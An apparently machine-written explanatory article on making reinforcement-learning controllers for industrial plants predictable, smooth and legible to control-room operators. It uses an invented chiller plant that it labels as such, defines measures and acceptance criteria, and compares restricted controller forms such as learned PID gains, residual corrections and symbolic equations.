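# Training learned controllers to behave predictably and legibly for plant operators

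## Why operators lose track of a learned controller

A learned controller is software that runs part of an industrial plant using a rule fitted by machine learning rather than written by an engineer. The fitting method is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, often in a simulator, and shifts toward those that score well. Learned controllers can run cooling systems, heating networks and chemical processes more cheaply than conventional automation. They can also act in ways that surprise the operators, who are still responsible for the plant. One response is to change the training so that operators can anticipate what the controller will do.

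### How people run a plant

The basic unit of plant control is the loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a target, and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the process. Engineers call the target the setpoint, and the quantity that the controller adjusts the manipulated variable. When a controller adjusts coolant flow to keep a tank at 60 °C, the setpoint is 60 °C and the manipulated variable is the coolant flow.

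Most loops in process plants use a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), whose whole rule fits on one line:

u = K · ( e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt )

Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, u is the controller's output, and K, Tᵢ and T_d are numbers an engineer tunes. The output has three parts: one proportional to the present gap, one that builds up for as long as the gap lasts, and one that depends on how fast the gap is changing. Operators, who watch the plant from a control room and are responsible for it during their shift, don't need the algebra. They know that if the tank runs hot, the coolant valve will open, and that it will open further if the tank stays hot.

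Control loops get their setpoints from a higher level. *Improved Cooling Tower Control of Legacy Chiller Plants* (Huang, Zuo and Sohn, 2017) describes the usual arrangement in a plant that makes chilled water for buildings. A low-level loop varies the speed of the cooling-tower fans to hold the water at its setpoint, and an upper level supplies that setpoint, which by convention stays at one nominal value. In older plants, an operator may have to enter any change by hand.

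In many plants, a written program called the sequence of operations runs the upper level, setting when equipment starts and stops and what setpoints it gets. ASHRAE (2021), the American engineering society for heating and cooling, publishes such sequences for chilled-water plants. Operators can easily follow these rules from the control room. In the Washington plant that Huang and colleagues studied, each chiller has a capacity of 970 tons of cooling, and a second one starts once the load has exceeded 923 tons (90% of one chiller's capacity, plus a margin of 50 tons) for 15 minutes. An operator who knows that rule can watch the load climb and predict when the second chiller will start.

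At every interval, model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effects of many possible moves, solves for the best sequence, and applies the start of it. Operators already have trouble with this, even without a neural network. According to the review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), operators used to single loops can find MPC unintuitive, and some switch it off when they don't understand or trust its actions.

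The historian is the plant's database of measurements, setpoints and operator actions over time. Its years of records show what operators do in a given situation, but seldom why.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning terms map fairly directly onto a plant. The state is what the instruments read now, and the action is what the controller can set. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy process that has a temperature and a concentration, each low, medium or high. Choosing "high coolant" at medium temperature lowers the temperature nine times in ten, and one time in ten a disturbance leaves it unchanged. Training has to find the best action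 for every combination of temperature and concentration, because disturbances will keep pushing the process off any single sequence of actions.

A real plant has a much larger grid. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane that ran chiller plants at two sites. Its state is 50 measurements, read every five minutes. Its action is 12 numbers, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands. Its reward for each step is minus the energy that the plant used in those five minutes, and training looks for the policy π that maximizes

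E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Limits on the actions and on predicted sensor readings sit alongside this sum as constraints.

A learned controller usually leaves the low-level loops in place. In the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, which Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyze in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, the learned controller overwrites only the supervisory commands, and the local controller still handles pumps, valves and temperatures. *A Practitioner’s Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications*, a presentation abstract from the IEEE Control Systems Society, likewise predicts that the technique will help tune and manage PID and MPC rather than replace them.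 So the loops still track their setpoints in the way operators are used to, and the surprises come from the setpoints themselves.

MPC also moves setpoints, but it solves an optimization problem online at every step, whereas reinforcement learning does nearly all its computing beforehand and leaves a trained function that takes very little computation to run, as Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*. An engineer who wonders about an MPC move can open the model, look at the forecast and see which limit was binding, but a trained policy network contains only weights and no such forecast.

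### An invented chiller plant

In this invented example, a plant cools a group of office buildings, and its controller acts every five minutes. Among other things, the controller sets the condenser-water setpoint, the target temperature of the water that returns from the cooling towers to carry heat away from the chillers. The operators have held that setpoint at 26 °C for years. A learned controller, trained to minimize electricity use, sets it to 21 °C on most summer afternoons because that uses the least electricity.

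Both numbers make physical sense. Colder condenser water means less work for the chillers' compressors and more for the tower fans. In the model Huang and colleagues use, fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so going from 80% speed to full speed nearly doubles it. Total power is lowest at the temperature where another degree of cooling would add more fan power than it would cut from the compressors, and that temperature shifts with the weather and the load. In their Washington plant, which normally holds 29.44 °C, the optimizer picked 21.44 °C for one hot July day, well above the chillers' 15 °C minimum.

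There may also be reasons for the habit of 26 °C. Most chillers need a minimum pressure difference between their hot and cold sides, so ASHRAE's sequences set a minimum "lift", the temperature difference between the water leaving the condenser and the chilled water going out. Condenser water that is too cold can bring lift below that minimum. The plant's data historian stores the value of 26 °C but not the reason for it. Someone may have picked it after a chiller tripped one night, or it may have been the number on the commissioning sheet and never changed.

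### What the objective leaves out

The sum that training maximizes includes energy but nothing about what the operator expects, so a policy that everyone in the control room can follow earns exactly as much reward as a baffling one with the same electricity bill. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) describes agents as having "no incentive" to be predictable.

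This would matter less if the cheapest behavior were unique and obvious, because an operator who knew the goal could then work out the moves. Often it is neither. Huang and colleagues simulated a year of their plant with an optimizer that could reset the condenser-water setpoint every hour, and then with one that could reset it only once a week. The hourly version saved 9.67% of the energy and the weekly version 9.58%. That is up to 8,760 changes a year against about 52, for a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. (Washington's weather was mild that year, and the authors put the small gap down to this, so a harsher climate might pull the two apart.)

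One April day in the same study shows the difference an operator would see. The daily optimizer held the setpoint at 15.44 °C all day. The hourly one held 15.44 °C until early afternoon, let the setpoint rise, jumped to 20.44 °C at five o'clock when the plant dropped from two chillers to one, and returned to 15.44 °C by seven. The daily schedule saved 16.13% and the hourly one 16.14%. An energy reward would score them nearly the same, so chance factors such as the random starting weights can determine which of two such policies training produces.

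Sometimes different setpoints give exactly the same result. On a hot, humid day the tower fans may already be at full speed and still not reach the setpoint, so lowering it further changes neither the water temperature nor the bill. Huang and colleagues call this a "flat range"; in one of their cases it ran from 21.44 to 24.44 °C. Within it, a controller trained on energy use can show the operator any setpoint, and change it every five minutes, without losing reward.

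Deliberate randomness also makes a learned controller hard to follow. A program that only repeats its best-known action never finds a better one, so training methods add exploration, which means trying other actions on purpose. Some add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action spread out, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out makes agents even less predictable. Engineers can usually switch exploration off once training ends, but Luo and colleagues had to keep some because their system went on learning from the live plant and retrained every day. At each step it sampled 100,000 candidate actions and discarded those it predicted would break a limit. It usually took the best of the rest, marking down any candidate on which its several neural networks disagreed. Some of the time it instead drew a candidate at random, and disagreement then counted in a candidate's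 favor. Networks tend to disagree where data are thin, so the exploratory moves probably leaned toward those the plant's staff had seen least.

A policy with the randomness removed always gives the same 12 outputs for the same 50 readings, so anyone who can run the network can predict what it will do. An operator can't run it in their head, and works instead from a few quantities such as the load, the weather and the hour. Two afternoons that look identical on those can differ on the other 47 readings, and the controller may treat them differently.

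### What operators use a forecast for

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automation leaves the operator to monitor whether the system works correctly and, when it doesn't, to call someone more experienced or take over. Both jobs depend on knowing what the system should be doing. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that supervisors without that skill wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for, and would be useless when they had to take over.

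Take fault-spotting in the invented plant. At two in the afternoon the tower fans speed up and the condenser water heads toward 21 °C. It could be a drifting temperature sensor or a mistyped setpoint. It could also be the controller saving electricity. Under the old regime any departure from 26 °C deserved a look. Suppose now that the controller surprises its operators 20 times a day and that a real fault, which also shows up as a surprise, occurs once a month. About one surprise in 600 is then a fault, and no one will go on checking for long. Bring the controller's own surprises down to one a day and the figure is about one in 30. (These rates are as invented as the plant.)

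Unfamiliar behavior can also be a sign of poor control. In the Darmstadt factory, the learned controller constantly switched the heat storage between charging and discharging, and never ran the second of two combined heat and power units. Lademann and colleagues trace this mainly to flaws in the set-up, namely missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discounting of later rewards. In the three-day trial on the real network, the supply fell short of its target temperature by 3.5 K on their measure, against 1.1 K for the rule-based program. Operators would have had good reason to question the pattern, but those who had learned to ignore odd behavior would have missed the problem.

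To decide whether to step in, an operator needs a different kind of forecast, one that covers the controller's next few moves. If the condenser water is at 21 °C and falling, the operator needs to know whether the controller is about to level off. An operator who steps in too early loses the savings, but waiting too long may trip the chiller. Operators know from experience what a PID loop will do next. Without that experience, the safe choice is to switch to manual and stay there.

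Taking over is harder still, because the operator inherits whatever state the controller has left. An operator who returns the setpoint from 21 °C to 26 °C in one step slows the fans and increases the load on the compressors, perhaps in the hottest hour of the day. Automatic fallbacks only partly help. The Darmstadt system returns control to the rule-based program if the storage temperature leaves its permitted band (45 to 85 °C during production), and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back inside. This protects the equipment, but the operator may see control pass back and forth between two programs that run the plant in quite different ways.

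### Training predictability in, or explaining afterward

Much research tries to explain a trained policy without changing it. For compressed-air systems, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) combines three methods: disturbing the inputs to see how the output responds, computing how sensitive the output is to each input, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. The analysis found that system pressure and demand forecasts dominated the controller's choices and that its behavior was physically plausible, which would matter to an engineer who has to approve it.

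Explaining each action is less useful to the operator on shift, who needs to expect a move before it happens, because the explanation comes with the move or after it. A controller that acts every five minutes also acts 288 times a day, which produces more explanations than anyone will read. Lademann and colleagues argue that the difficulty is broader than explaining individual actions, because even a well-performing controller may run the plant in a pattern far from the rule-based one its operators know. Explanations might teach operators the new pattern over months, but only if the pattern is simple enough to learn, and training on an energy reward doesn't ensure that.

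Training a controller to be predictable means changing its policy, through an objective or a controller design that discourages or prevents surprising behavior. Jarne Ornia and colleagues change the objective by subtracting a penalty for hard-to-predict behavior from the usual reward, with a weight that the designer sets. They note that not every agent needs this. In the invented plant, the result might be a controller that still gets to 21 °C but goes down half a degree at a time, or one that stops at 24 °C because no operator has ever run the plant colder, and gives up some of the savings.

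## Deciding what kind of predictability to require

The controller that lowers the temperature half a degree at a time is smooth, and the one that stops at 24 °C is familiar. An operator might call either one predictable, so an engineer asked for "a predictable controller" has to guess which kind to train.

People tend to confuse five properties of controllers. A controller is smooth if it makes small moves and seldom changes direction. It is familiar if it acts much as operators do in the same situation. It is predictable if an observer who knows its goal can say what it will do next. It is legible if an observer can tell its goal from its first moves. It is consistent if a new version acts as the previous one did in the same situation.

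Researchers don't agree on the words either. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) calls motion predictable when it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) calls that "explicable" and keeps "predictable" for behavior whose opening leaves few possible continuations. In one of its examples, a robot with an arm sticking out takes a detour to avoid hitting a wall. The detour puzzles an observer who doesn't know about the arm, but once the robot has set off, it can finish in only one way. Behavior can also be explicable without being predictable in this second sense. In a chiller plant, operators may sometimes start the second chiller early and sometimes ride out the peak with one. Either choice by a controller would seem normal to them, but they couldn't tell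 which it would make.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) distinguishes two quantities: the distance between the agent's plan and the nearest plan the observer expected, and the observer's ability to predict the rest of a plan from its beginning. A plant can estimate the first from historian data and measure the second by asking operators for forecasts.

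### Three setpoint tracks

Suppose the condenser-water setpoint in the invented plant starts at 26 °C and three different controllers each act five times, over 25 minutes.

| Track | Setpoints (°C) | Total movement | Largest move | Reversals | Mean distance from 26 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 26, 21, 21, 21, 21, 21 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ramp | 26, 25, 24, 23, 22, 21 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Zigzag | 26, 25, 26, 25, 26, 25 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |

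Total movement is the sum of the sizes of the moves, Σ|uₖ₊₁ − uₖ|, where uₖ is the setpoint at step k. Control engineers call it total variation. Skogestad and Grimholt use it to measure how much a controller adjusts its valve or motor in a chapter on tuning smooth PID controllers. Total movement is 5 for all three tracks, although no operator would confuse them.

However, total variation also counts useful change, as *Performance Portrait Method* explains. A total of zero would mean that the controller never did anything. Subtracting the net change from start to finish fixes this by leaving only the movement that the controller later undid. The result is 0 for the jump, 0 for the ramp and 4 for the zigzag. *Further experimental results on modelling and algebraic control* applies the same correction to the output temperature of a heating-cooling process, where any steady rise or fall scores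 zero.

The corrected figure still can't distinguish the jump from the ramp, so the engineer also needs the largest move. Reversals, the number of times the setpoint changes direction, show the zigzag most directly. Plants already count reversals. ManualsLib's *Section 8 Control Loop Asset Monitor (CLAM)*, a manual for ABB's plant software, includes both valve travel per hour and valve reversals per hour as standard indices. A raw count treats a 0.05 °C wobble the same as a 5 °C swing, so the definition should ignore changes below some small size.

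Reinforcement learning researchers usually use a different score. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, split the control signal into its frequencies and weight each one's amplitude by the frequency, so that rapid oscillation counts most. *DAMPER* (2026) reports a score of this kind alongside the reward, over five training runs per method. The score is useful for comparing algorithms on one task, but Mysore and colleagues caution that comparing scores between problems isn't necessarily meaningful, so a plant can't take its threshold from drone results. Operators also can't check a frequency score against the trend display, as they can a reversal count.

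The zigzag looks best in the last column because it never strays more than a degree from what the operators are used to. That column also depends on how long the engineer measures. If the jump and the ramp both stay at 21 °C once they reach it, their mean distances over a six-hour afternoon are 5 and 4.86, so the difference between them almost disappears.

A controller stuck at 26 °C would score zero in every column. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where a failed policy that barely moves can get an excellent smoothness score. Every requirement of this kind therefore needs to be paired with a minimum performance requirement. Skogestad and Grimholt include one when they recommend control that is the "smoothest possible subject to acceptable disturbance rejection". If a valve must move 20% to cancel the worst expected disturbance, and the temperature may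 drift by up to 4 °C, then the controller has to move the valve at least 5% per degree to keep the temperature within that limit.

### Measures that need a record or a person

Measuring distance from 26 °C works only because the invented operators never moved the setpoint. Where operators adjust it, the controller has to be compared with what they did under similar load and weather, and it makes sense to scale the distance by how much operators differ from one another. A departure of 2 °C is unremarkable where shifts routinely differ by 3 °C, but large where everyone stays within half a degree. The criterion should also state what happens in conditions no operator has faced, where there is nothing to compare with.

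Recorded practice is also only indirect evidence of what operators expect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes modeling people's expectations from the motions they would choose or endorse, then refining the model using the times they stepped in to correct the robot. The paper calls this model a proxy and proposes checking it against measures such as how accurately people anticipate the robot and how often they intervene.

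The direct measure of predictability is how often the setpoint lands within some tolerance of operators' forecasts. This accuracy depends on the forecaster as well as the controller. An operator who always expects no change will be off by an average of 1 °C on all three tracks, because the average error is then the total movement divided by the number of steps. An operator who expects the last move to repeat will be off by an average of 0.2 °C on the ramp, 1.8 °C on the zigzag and 2 °C on the jump. An operator who has noticed that the zigzag alternates can forecast it perfectly but would still want the zigzag fixed.

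Software can compute a substitute measure of predictability without asking anyone. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state given the states so far. It measures how well an ideal forecaster with plenty of past data could predict the next state. Any track that repeats exactly forever, even a zigzag, has an entropy rate of zero, the best possible score.

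Measuring legibility requires a list of goals the controller might have. The measure can be the share of operators who pick the right goal after the first move, or how many moves they need to see. Say the controller lowers the setpoint either for a one-degree trim or to settle at 21 °C for the afternoon. The jump reveals the goal at once. The ramp's first move, to 25 °C, fits both goals, so the operator has to wait for the second move. The jump is therefore the most legible track, even though it scores worst on largest move. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, called the two properties "fundamentally different and often contradictory". Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate this with a robot hand reaching for one of two objects. People expect the hand to go straight to its target, but it reveals the target sooner if it first bends away from the other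 object.

Consistency measures how closely two versions of a policy agree on the same states. The engineer feeds one set of recorded plant readings to the old policy and the new one and measures how far apart their outputs are, without letting either run the plant. Comparing two finished tracks doesn't work because the controllers receive the same readings only at the first step. In the example, the jump controller's output at that step is 21 °C and the ramp controller's is 25 °C, a difference of four degrees. After that, the plant is in a different state under each controller, so part of any difference comes from the plant.

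Retraining a controller can change its behavior even if the engineer changes nothing. Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents on a simulated pendulum with the same algorithm, TD3. Their smoothness scores averaged 43.9, with a spread of plus or minus 30.9, so some were far jerkier than others. When they trained drone controllers with an earlier method, only a few were fit to fly.

### Which job needs which property

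Operators do routine monitoring in glances. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A glance is enough if the trend line is smooth and roughly where operators expect it. Bainbridge also reports that experienced operators bring a process to a new level with the fewest possible actions, while beginners make it oscillate around the target, so a zigzagging trend line would look to an experienced operator like a beginner's work.

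Predictability matters more for fault detection, where smoothness can even do harm. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, as Bainbridge put it, by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. As a cooling tower fouls, the fans can speed up slightly every day while the water temperature stays flat. An operator will catch this only by knowing how fast the fans should run in that weather. Consistency matters too, because that knowledge takes months to build and retraining the controller could make it wrong overnight.

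Operators need very accurate forecasts to be able to check every surprise for a fault. The controller in the invented plant makes 288 decisions a day, so an operator who forecasts 90% of them correctly is still surprised about 29 times, too often to check each one. Limiting surprises to one a day would take about 99.7% accuracy.

The target becomes reachable if the operator checks less often. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate and by methods people can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. An operator who checks once an hour relies on 24 forecasts a day, so one surprise a day corresponds to about 96% accuracy.

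The state of the plant matters most for takeover. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, and a sudden takeover allows no such time. Limits on the largest move help, since the plant won't be in the middle of responding to a five-degree step. Familiarity helps too, because operators already know how to bring the plant back from conditions they have run by hand. With a legible controller, they can also see whether the setpoint is about to level off, which may make the takeover unnecessary.

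No controller is likely to be best on all five, so someone has to choose which matter most. In the invented plant, the savings come from running at 21 °C, an unfamiliar temperature. If the managers mostly fear missed faults, they might accept that temperature but require the controller to reach it predictably. The choice can also differ between outputs of the same controller. Skogestad and Grimholt recommend tight control for a variable held close to a limit but see no reason for it with most liquid levels. Similarly, a plant might require more predictability for chiller starts than for small setpoint trims.

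### Writing the acceptance criterion

The predictability criterion should exist before training begins. Otherwise, people may be tempted to set the threshold just below what the finished controller achieves. In *ELEVATE* (2026), AI agents train controllers for a four-legged robot, and the agent responsible for a controller has to declare before training how it will evaluate the result. Evaluations in which the robot gets artificial assistance don't count toward acceptance.

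A usable criterion names the signal, the conditions, the statistic and the threshold. For the condenser-water setpoint it might read:

> In simulations using weather and load from 30 summer days held out of training, the controller never moves the setpoint by more than 1 °C at a time and reverses its direction at most once in any hour, not counting changes under 0.2 °C. Operators forecast the setpoint an hour ahead to within 1 °C, with at most one miss in 24 forecasts. The plant uses at least 5% less electricity than with a constant 26 °C setpoint.

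The jump fails on its first move and the zigzag on its reversals. The ramp meets both limits, and whether it passes then depends on the forecasts and the electricity. (The thresholds are invented. A real plant could take the limit on moves from the largest one its operators make by hand on an ordinary day.)

The limit on moves applies to the largest move, not the average. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and an average would hide it. The test is also more useful if it doesn't repeat the training penalty. A controller trained with a penalty on total movement would receive the same penalty for all three tracks, so a test of total movement would add nothing.

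The test conditions need as much care as the thresholds, because results from 30 mild days are weak evidence of how a controller will behave in a heat wave or with a failed sensor. The results should also come from new runs on the finished controller. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) counts only trials generated after the developers have frozen the network, because training runs can make a controller look better than it is.

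A stricter requirement also takes more evidence to verify. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than one hourly forecast in 24, an engineer would need about 70 forecasts in a row without a miss, assuming the forecasts are independent. Showing that they miss no more than one five-minute forecast in 288 would take about 860, which is more than most operators would tolerate.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) allows three outcomes for a trained controller: deploy it, defer to the fallback control, or reject it. The reasoning is that wrongly deploying a controller can cause safety violations, whereas holding back has only the drawbacks of the fallback. In the invented plant, those are another few weeks at 26 °C and a higher electricity bill. Suppose the operators miss one of 30 forecasts. That is better than the limit of one in 24, but a controller that only just met the limit would do as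 well or better in about 64% of such tests, and a somewhat worse one would often do so too. The plant should therefore stay at 26 °C while the operators make more forecasts.

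## Choosing a controller form that operators already know

Once the acceptance criterion exists, the engineer has to decide what the policy may adjust and what form its rule may take. This choice comes before any training penalty because a restricted form can rule out some surprising moves, while a penalty only discourages them during training.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to use reinforcement learning with a building's PID control. It can tune the gains of an existing loop, replace the loop, work with MPC, or supply setpoints and schedules. The physical equipment is the same in each case, but operators can predict less from what they already know as the policy takes over more of the control.

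### Learning only the gains

The most restricted option keeps the PID rule and uses training only to set its gains. An operator who knows the loop can still predict which way it will move. In the invented chiller plant, a PI loop (PID without the derivative term) speeds up the tower fans when the condenser water is warmer than its setpoint. Suppose one degree above setpoint immediately added 10 percentage points of fan speed before training and adds 25 afterward. Operators will underestimate the change in fan speed until they have watched the new tuning for a few shifts.

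In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained a PID controller directly on a real rig at Honeywell, where a pump holds the water in a tank at a set level. The policy had only four parameters: the three PID gains and a fourth that limits the build-up of the integral term while the pump is at its limit. They changed the target level every four minutes during training, and the software could switch back to gains known to be stable if tracking got too poor.

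Performance peaked in less than 40 minutes. Over three training runs, the accumulated error averaged 39.3 on the paper's scale, against 47.7 for SIMC, a standard tuning rule, and 54.1 for Accutune III, Honeywell's automatic tuner. The comparison is rough, because the other two methods are designed for different objectives and Accutune needs only about 10 minutes. Still, the training produces an ordinary PID controller that runs on existing hardware.

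In the chiller plant, this form would give up nearly all the savings, because better gains only hold the water closer to 26 °C.

### Gains that change while the plant runs

A PID loop is much harder to anticipate if a network keeps changing its gains. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) simulated a chemical reactor in which a small network chose new PID gains every 12.5 seconds. In normal operation this performed better than a PID controller with fixed gains, although they call the benefit marginal.

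They then raised the target concentration of B close to the highest the reactor can reach. At moderate temperatures, a hotter cooling jacket produces more B, but above about 390 K a second reaction uses up B faster, so more heat lowers its concentration. The fixed PID controller and the first network both kept a large positive gain and went unstable. After retraining that included this region, the network lowered the gain there and the reactor settled. The scores were −6.81 for the fixed controller, −4.04 for the first network and −2.07 for the retrained one, where closer to zero is better.

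Operators might find the retrained controller the strangest of the three. They are used to this loop heating when the concentration is low, but near the peak the retrained controller heats less, and the permitted range for that gain, −5 to 25, would even let it cool. There is a good physical reason for this, but operators who seldom run the reactor near the peak may not know it.

Training can also favor gains that settle. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a single network in simulation to tune PI loops on many processes. They penalized every change in the gains, much as a move penalty does for control moves, so that the network would converge on constant values and not react to every disturbance. On a simulated water tank, the gains nearly settled within about four minutes.

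The tuner starts adjusting again if the process changes. In one test, the process gradually slowed until it took 2.5 times as long to respond. With the tuner running, the mean squared error at the next setpoint change was 0.006, compared with 0.0673 when the gains were left unchanged. (The paper reports a 100-fold improvement, but its figures give about 11-fold.) Retuning can also hide a fault, much as running the fans faster can hide fouling in a cooling tower. Showing the gains on the operators' trend display would let them see the change.

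Engineers can also give operators a known state to expect when tuning goes badly. The algorithm in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) returns to a baseline set of gains whenever running performance gets worse than a benchmark.

### Learning setpoints

The next option keeps the existing loops unchanged and has the policy choose their setpoints. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a building controller outputs small changes to the thermostat setpoint, clipped to a comfort range, and the existing PID loop tracks the result. Operators already know how the loop responds to a setpoint, so the only thing they may fail to predict is which setpoint the policy will choose next.

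In the invented plant, this form loses very little performance because it can reach 21 °C. It loses more in processes that need several valves to move together quickly, because the policy can't act faster than the loops can follow.

A batch plant can retain more structure than that by keeping its written operating recipe. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the policy adjusts only the parameters of the recipe and of the PID controllers. Operators then know the order of the steps in advance, though not the exact parameter values. With an ordinary policy, according to the paper, the current action gives no information about future decisions.

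The policy may not need to run on the plant. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a learning agent as a "discovery tool" to find non-obvious settings for a simulated industrial process. The managers of the invented plant could do the same. If training shows that 21 °C is cheapest on summer afternoons, an engineer can check the chillers' limits and write 21 °C into the sequence of operations. In a climate as mild as Washington's, where hourly changes added so little in Huang and colleagues' simulations, the plant might lose almost nothing by using a fixed setting.

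### Adding a bounded correction

Residual reinforcement learning keeps the existing controller and adds a learned correction to its output. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the method to engine control units, writes the action as a sum:

action = π_H(s) + π_θ(s)

Here π_H is the handwritten controller, π_θ is the learned correction, and s is the current state. The correction is meant to be small, so exploration during training stays close to a controller that already works. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) explicitly limits this kind of correction.

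With a hard limit, operators know that the action will stay within a fixed distance of the one they expect. Suppose the correction in the invented plant may change the condenser-water setpoint by up to 2 °C either way. The cheapest temperature on a summer afternoon is 21 °C, so the correction stays at −2 °C. The operators see a steady 24 °C, which is easy to follow, but the plant loses the savings between 24 °C and 21 °C, and the setpoint no longer responds to the weather, so a constant set by hand would do as well.

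Operators also learn less from a correction at its limit. The setpoint reads 24 °C whether the policy would otherwise have chosen 23.9 °C or 15 °C, so they have no warning of when the setpoint will start moving again. A similar problem has come up in work on robot arms. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes an earlier system that paired a learned correction with a safety shield, a filter that intervenes when the correction isn't safe. On arms with many joints, the shield's activation rate reached about 70%. At that rate, anyone trying to predict the arm's movements has to understand the shield as well as the policy.

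It also matters where the engineer adds the correction. A correction added to the fan speed can't hold the water at 24 °C if the PI loop's setpoint is still 26 °C. The loop's integral term keeps adjusting the fans until the water is back at 26 °C, which gradually cancels any steady correction. The correction can still change how the water gets to 26 °C.

### Restricting the policy to a short equation

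An engineer can also restrict the rule itself. Hein and Labisch did this at Siemens in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021), using a simulated reactor from the company's plant-control software. The Chylla-Haase reactor is a standard test problem, a stirred tank that makes polymer in batches. The controller has to heat the tank at the start and then cool it, because the reaction gives off heat. Normally a PID loop takes the operator's target temperature as its setpoint. Hein and Labisch kept the loop but used an equation to calculate its setpoint.

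They simulated 100 batches, changing the setpoint once in each, at a random time, to a value between 352 and 365 K. They trained a neural network on the data to predict how the reactor would respond. Then they searched for equations by genetic programming, which starts with random candidates, keeps the better ones and recombines their parts. Each generation had 500 candidates, built from basic arithmetic and the plant's variables, including their values up to 50 seconds earlier. A candidate scored well if the neural network predicted that it would keep the reactor close to the intended temperature.

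After 100 rounds, the search returned the best equation at each level of complexity. Beyond a complexity of about 10, longer equations hardly scored better. After talking to domain experts, Hein and Labisch chose one with a complexity of 9, which matches the nine numbers, variables and operations in its line of code. They give it in normalized units. In kelvin, it works out to:

setpoint = S + (S − T) − (T − T₃₀) − 6.5

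S is the temperature the operator wants, T is the current temperature, and T₃₀ is the temperature 30 seconds ago. To calculate the setpoint, the rule starts from S, adds any shortfall, subtracts the rise over the last 30 seconds, and subtracts another 6.5 K, probably to allow for the heat of the reaction. If the operator wants 362 K and the reactor has gone from 359 to 360 K in the last 30 seconds, the setpoint is 362 + 2 − 1 − 6.5 = 356.5 K. The software then limits the setpoint to between 352 and 365 K.

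Hein and Labisch tested the equation against the default PID control in the original simulation, at four intended temperatures. The equation reduced the deviation from the intended temperature by 0.3% at 352 K, 33.5% at 358 K, 37.7% at 362 K and 30.1% at 365 K.

The weak result at 352 K follows from the equation. When the reactor is steady at that temperature, the formula gives 345.5 K and the lower limit raises this to 352 K, which is also what the default control sends. The two controllers therefore do nearly the same thing after the initial heating. An engineer could have worked this out by hand in advance from the equation, but not from a neural network's weights.

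Anyone who has the equation can predict its output, but the output isn't smooth. In the 352 K and 358 K batches, the setpoint went to the 365 K maximum at the start and dropped to the 352 K minimum within about 100 seconds. The equation also changes what the setpoint means, because operators are used to reading it as the temperature the reactor will reach. In the 358 K batch, the setpoint stayed at 352 K for about five minutes while the reactor stayed near 358 K, as intended. An operator who hadn't learned the equation could take this for a fault. Showing the intended temperature beside the calculated setpoint would help.

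The performance lost to this restriction is unknown, because Hein and Labisch compared the equation only with the default control and not with an unrestricted network. They also ran all their tests in simulation, with the feed rate fixed.

For the invented chiller plant, an equation might set the condenser water 3 °C above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, but never below 21 °C. The wet-bulb temperature is roughly the coldest that a cooling tower can make its water. Operators who can see the weather reading can work out the setpoint themselves. The equation would do badly on days when the cheapest setpoint depends on a factor it leaves out, such as which chiller is running.

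### Starting a network from a linear controller

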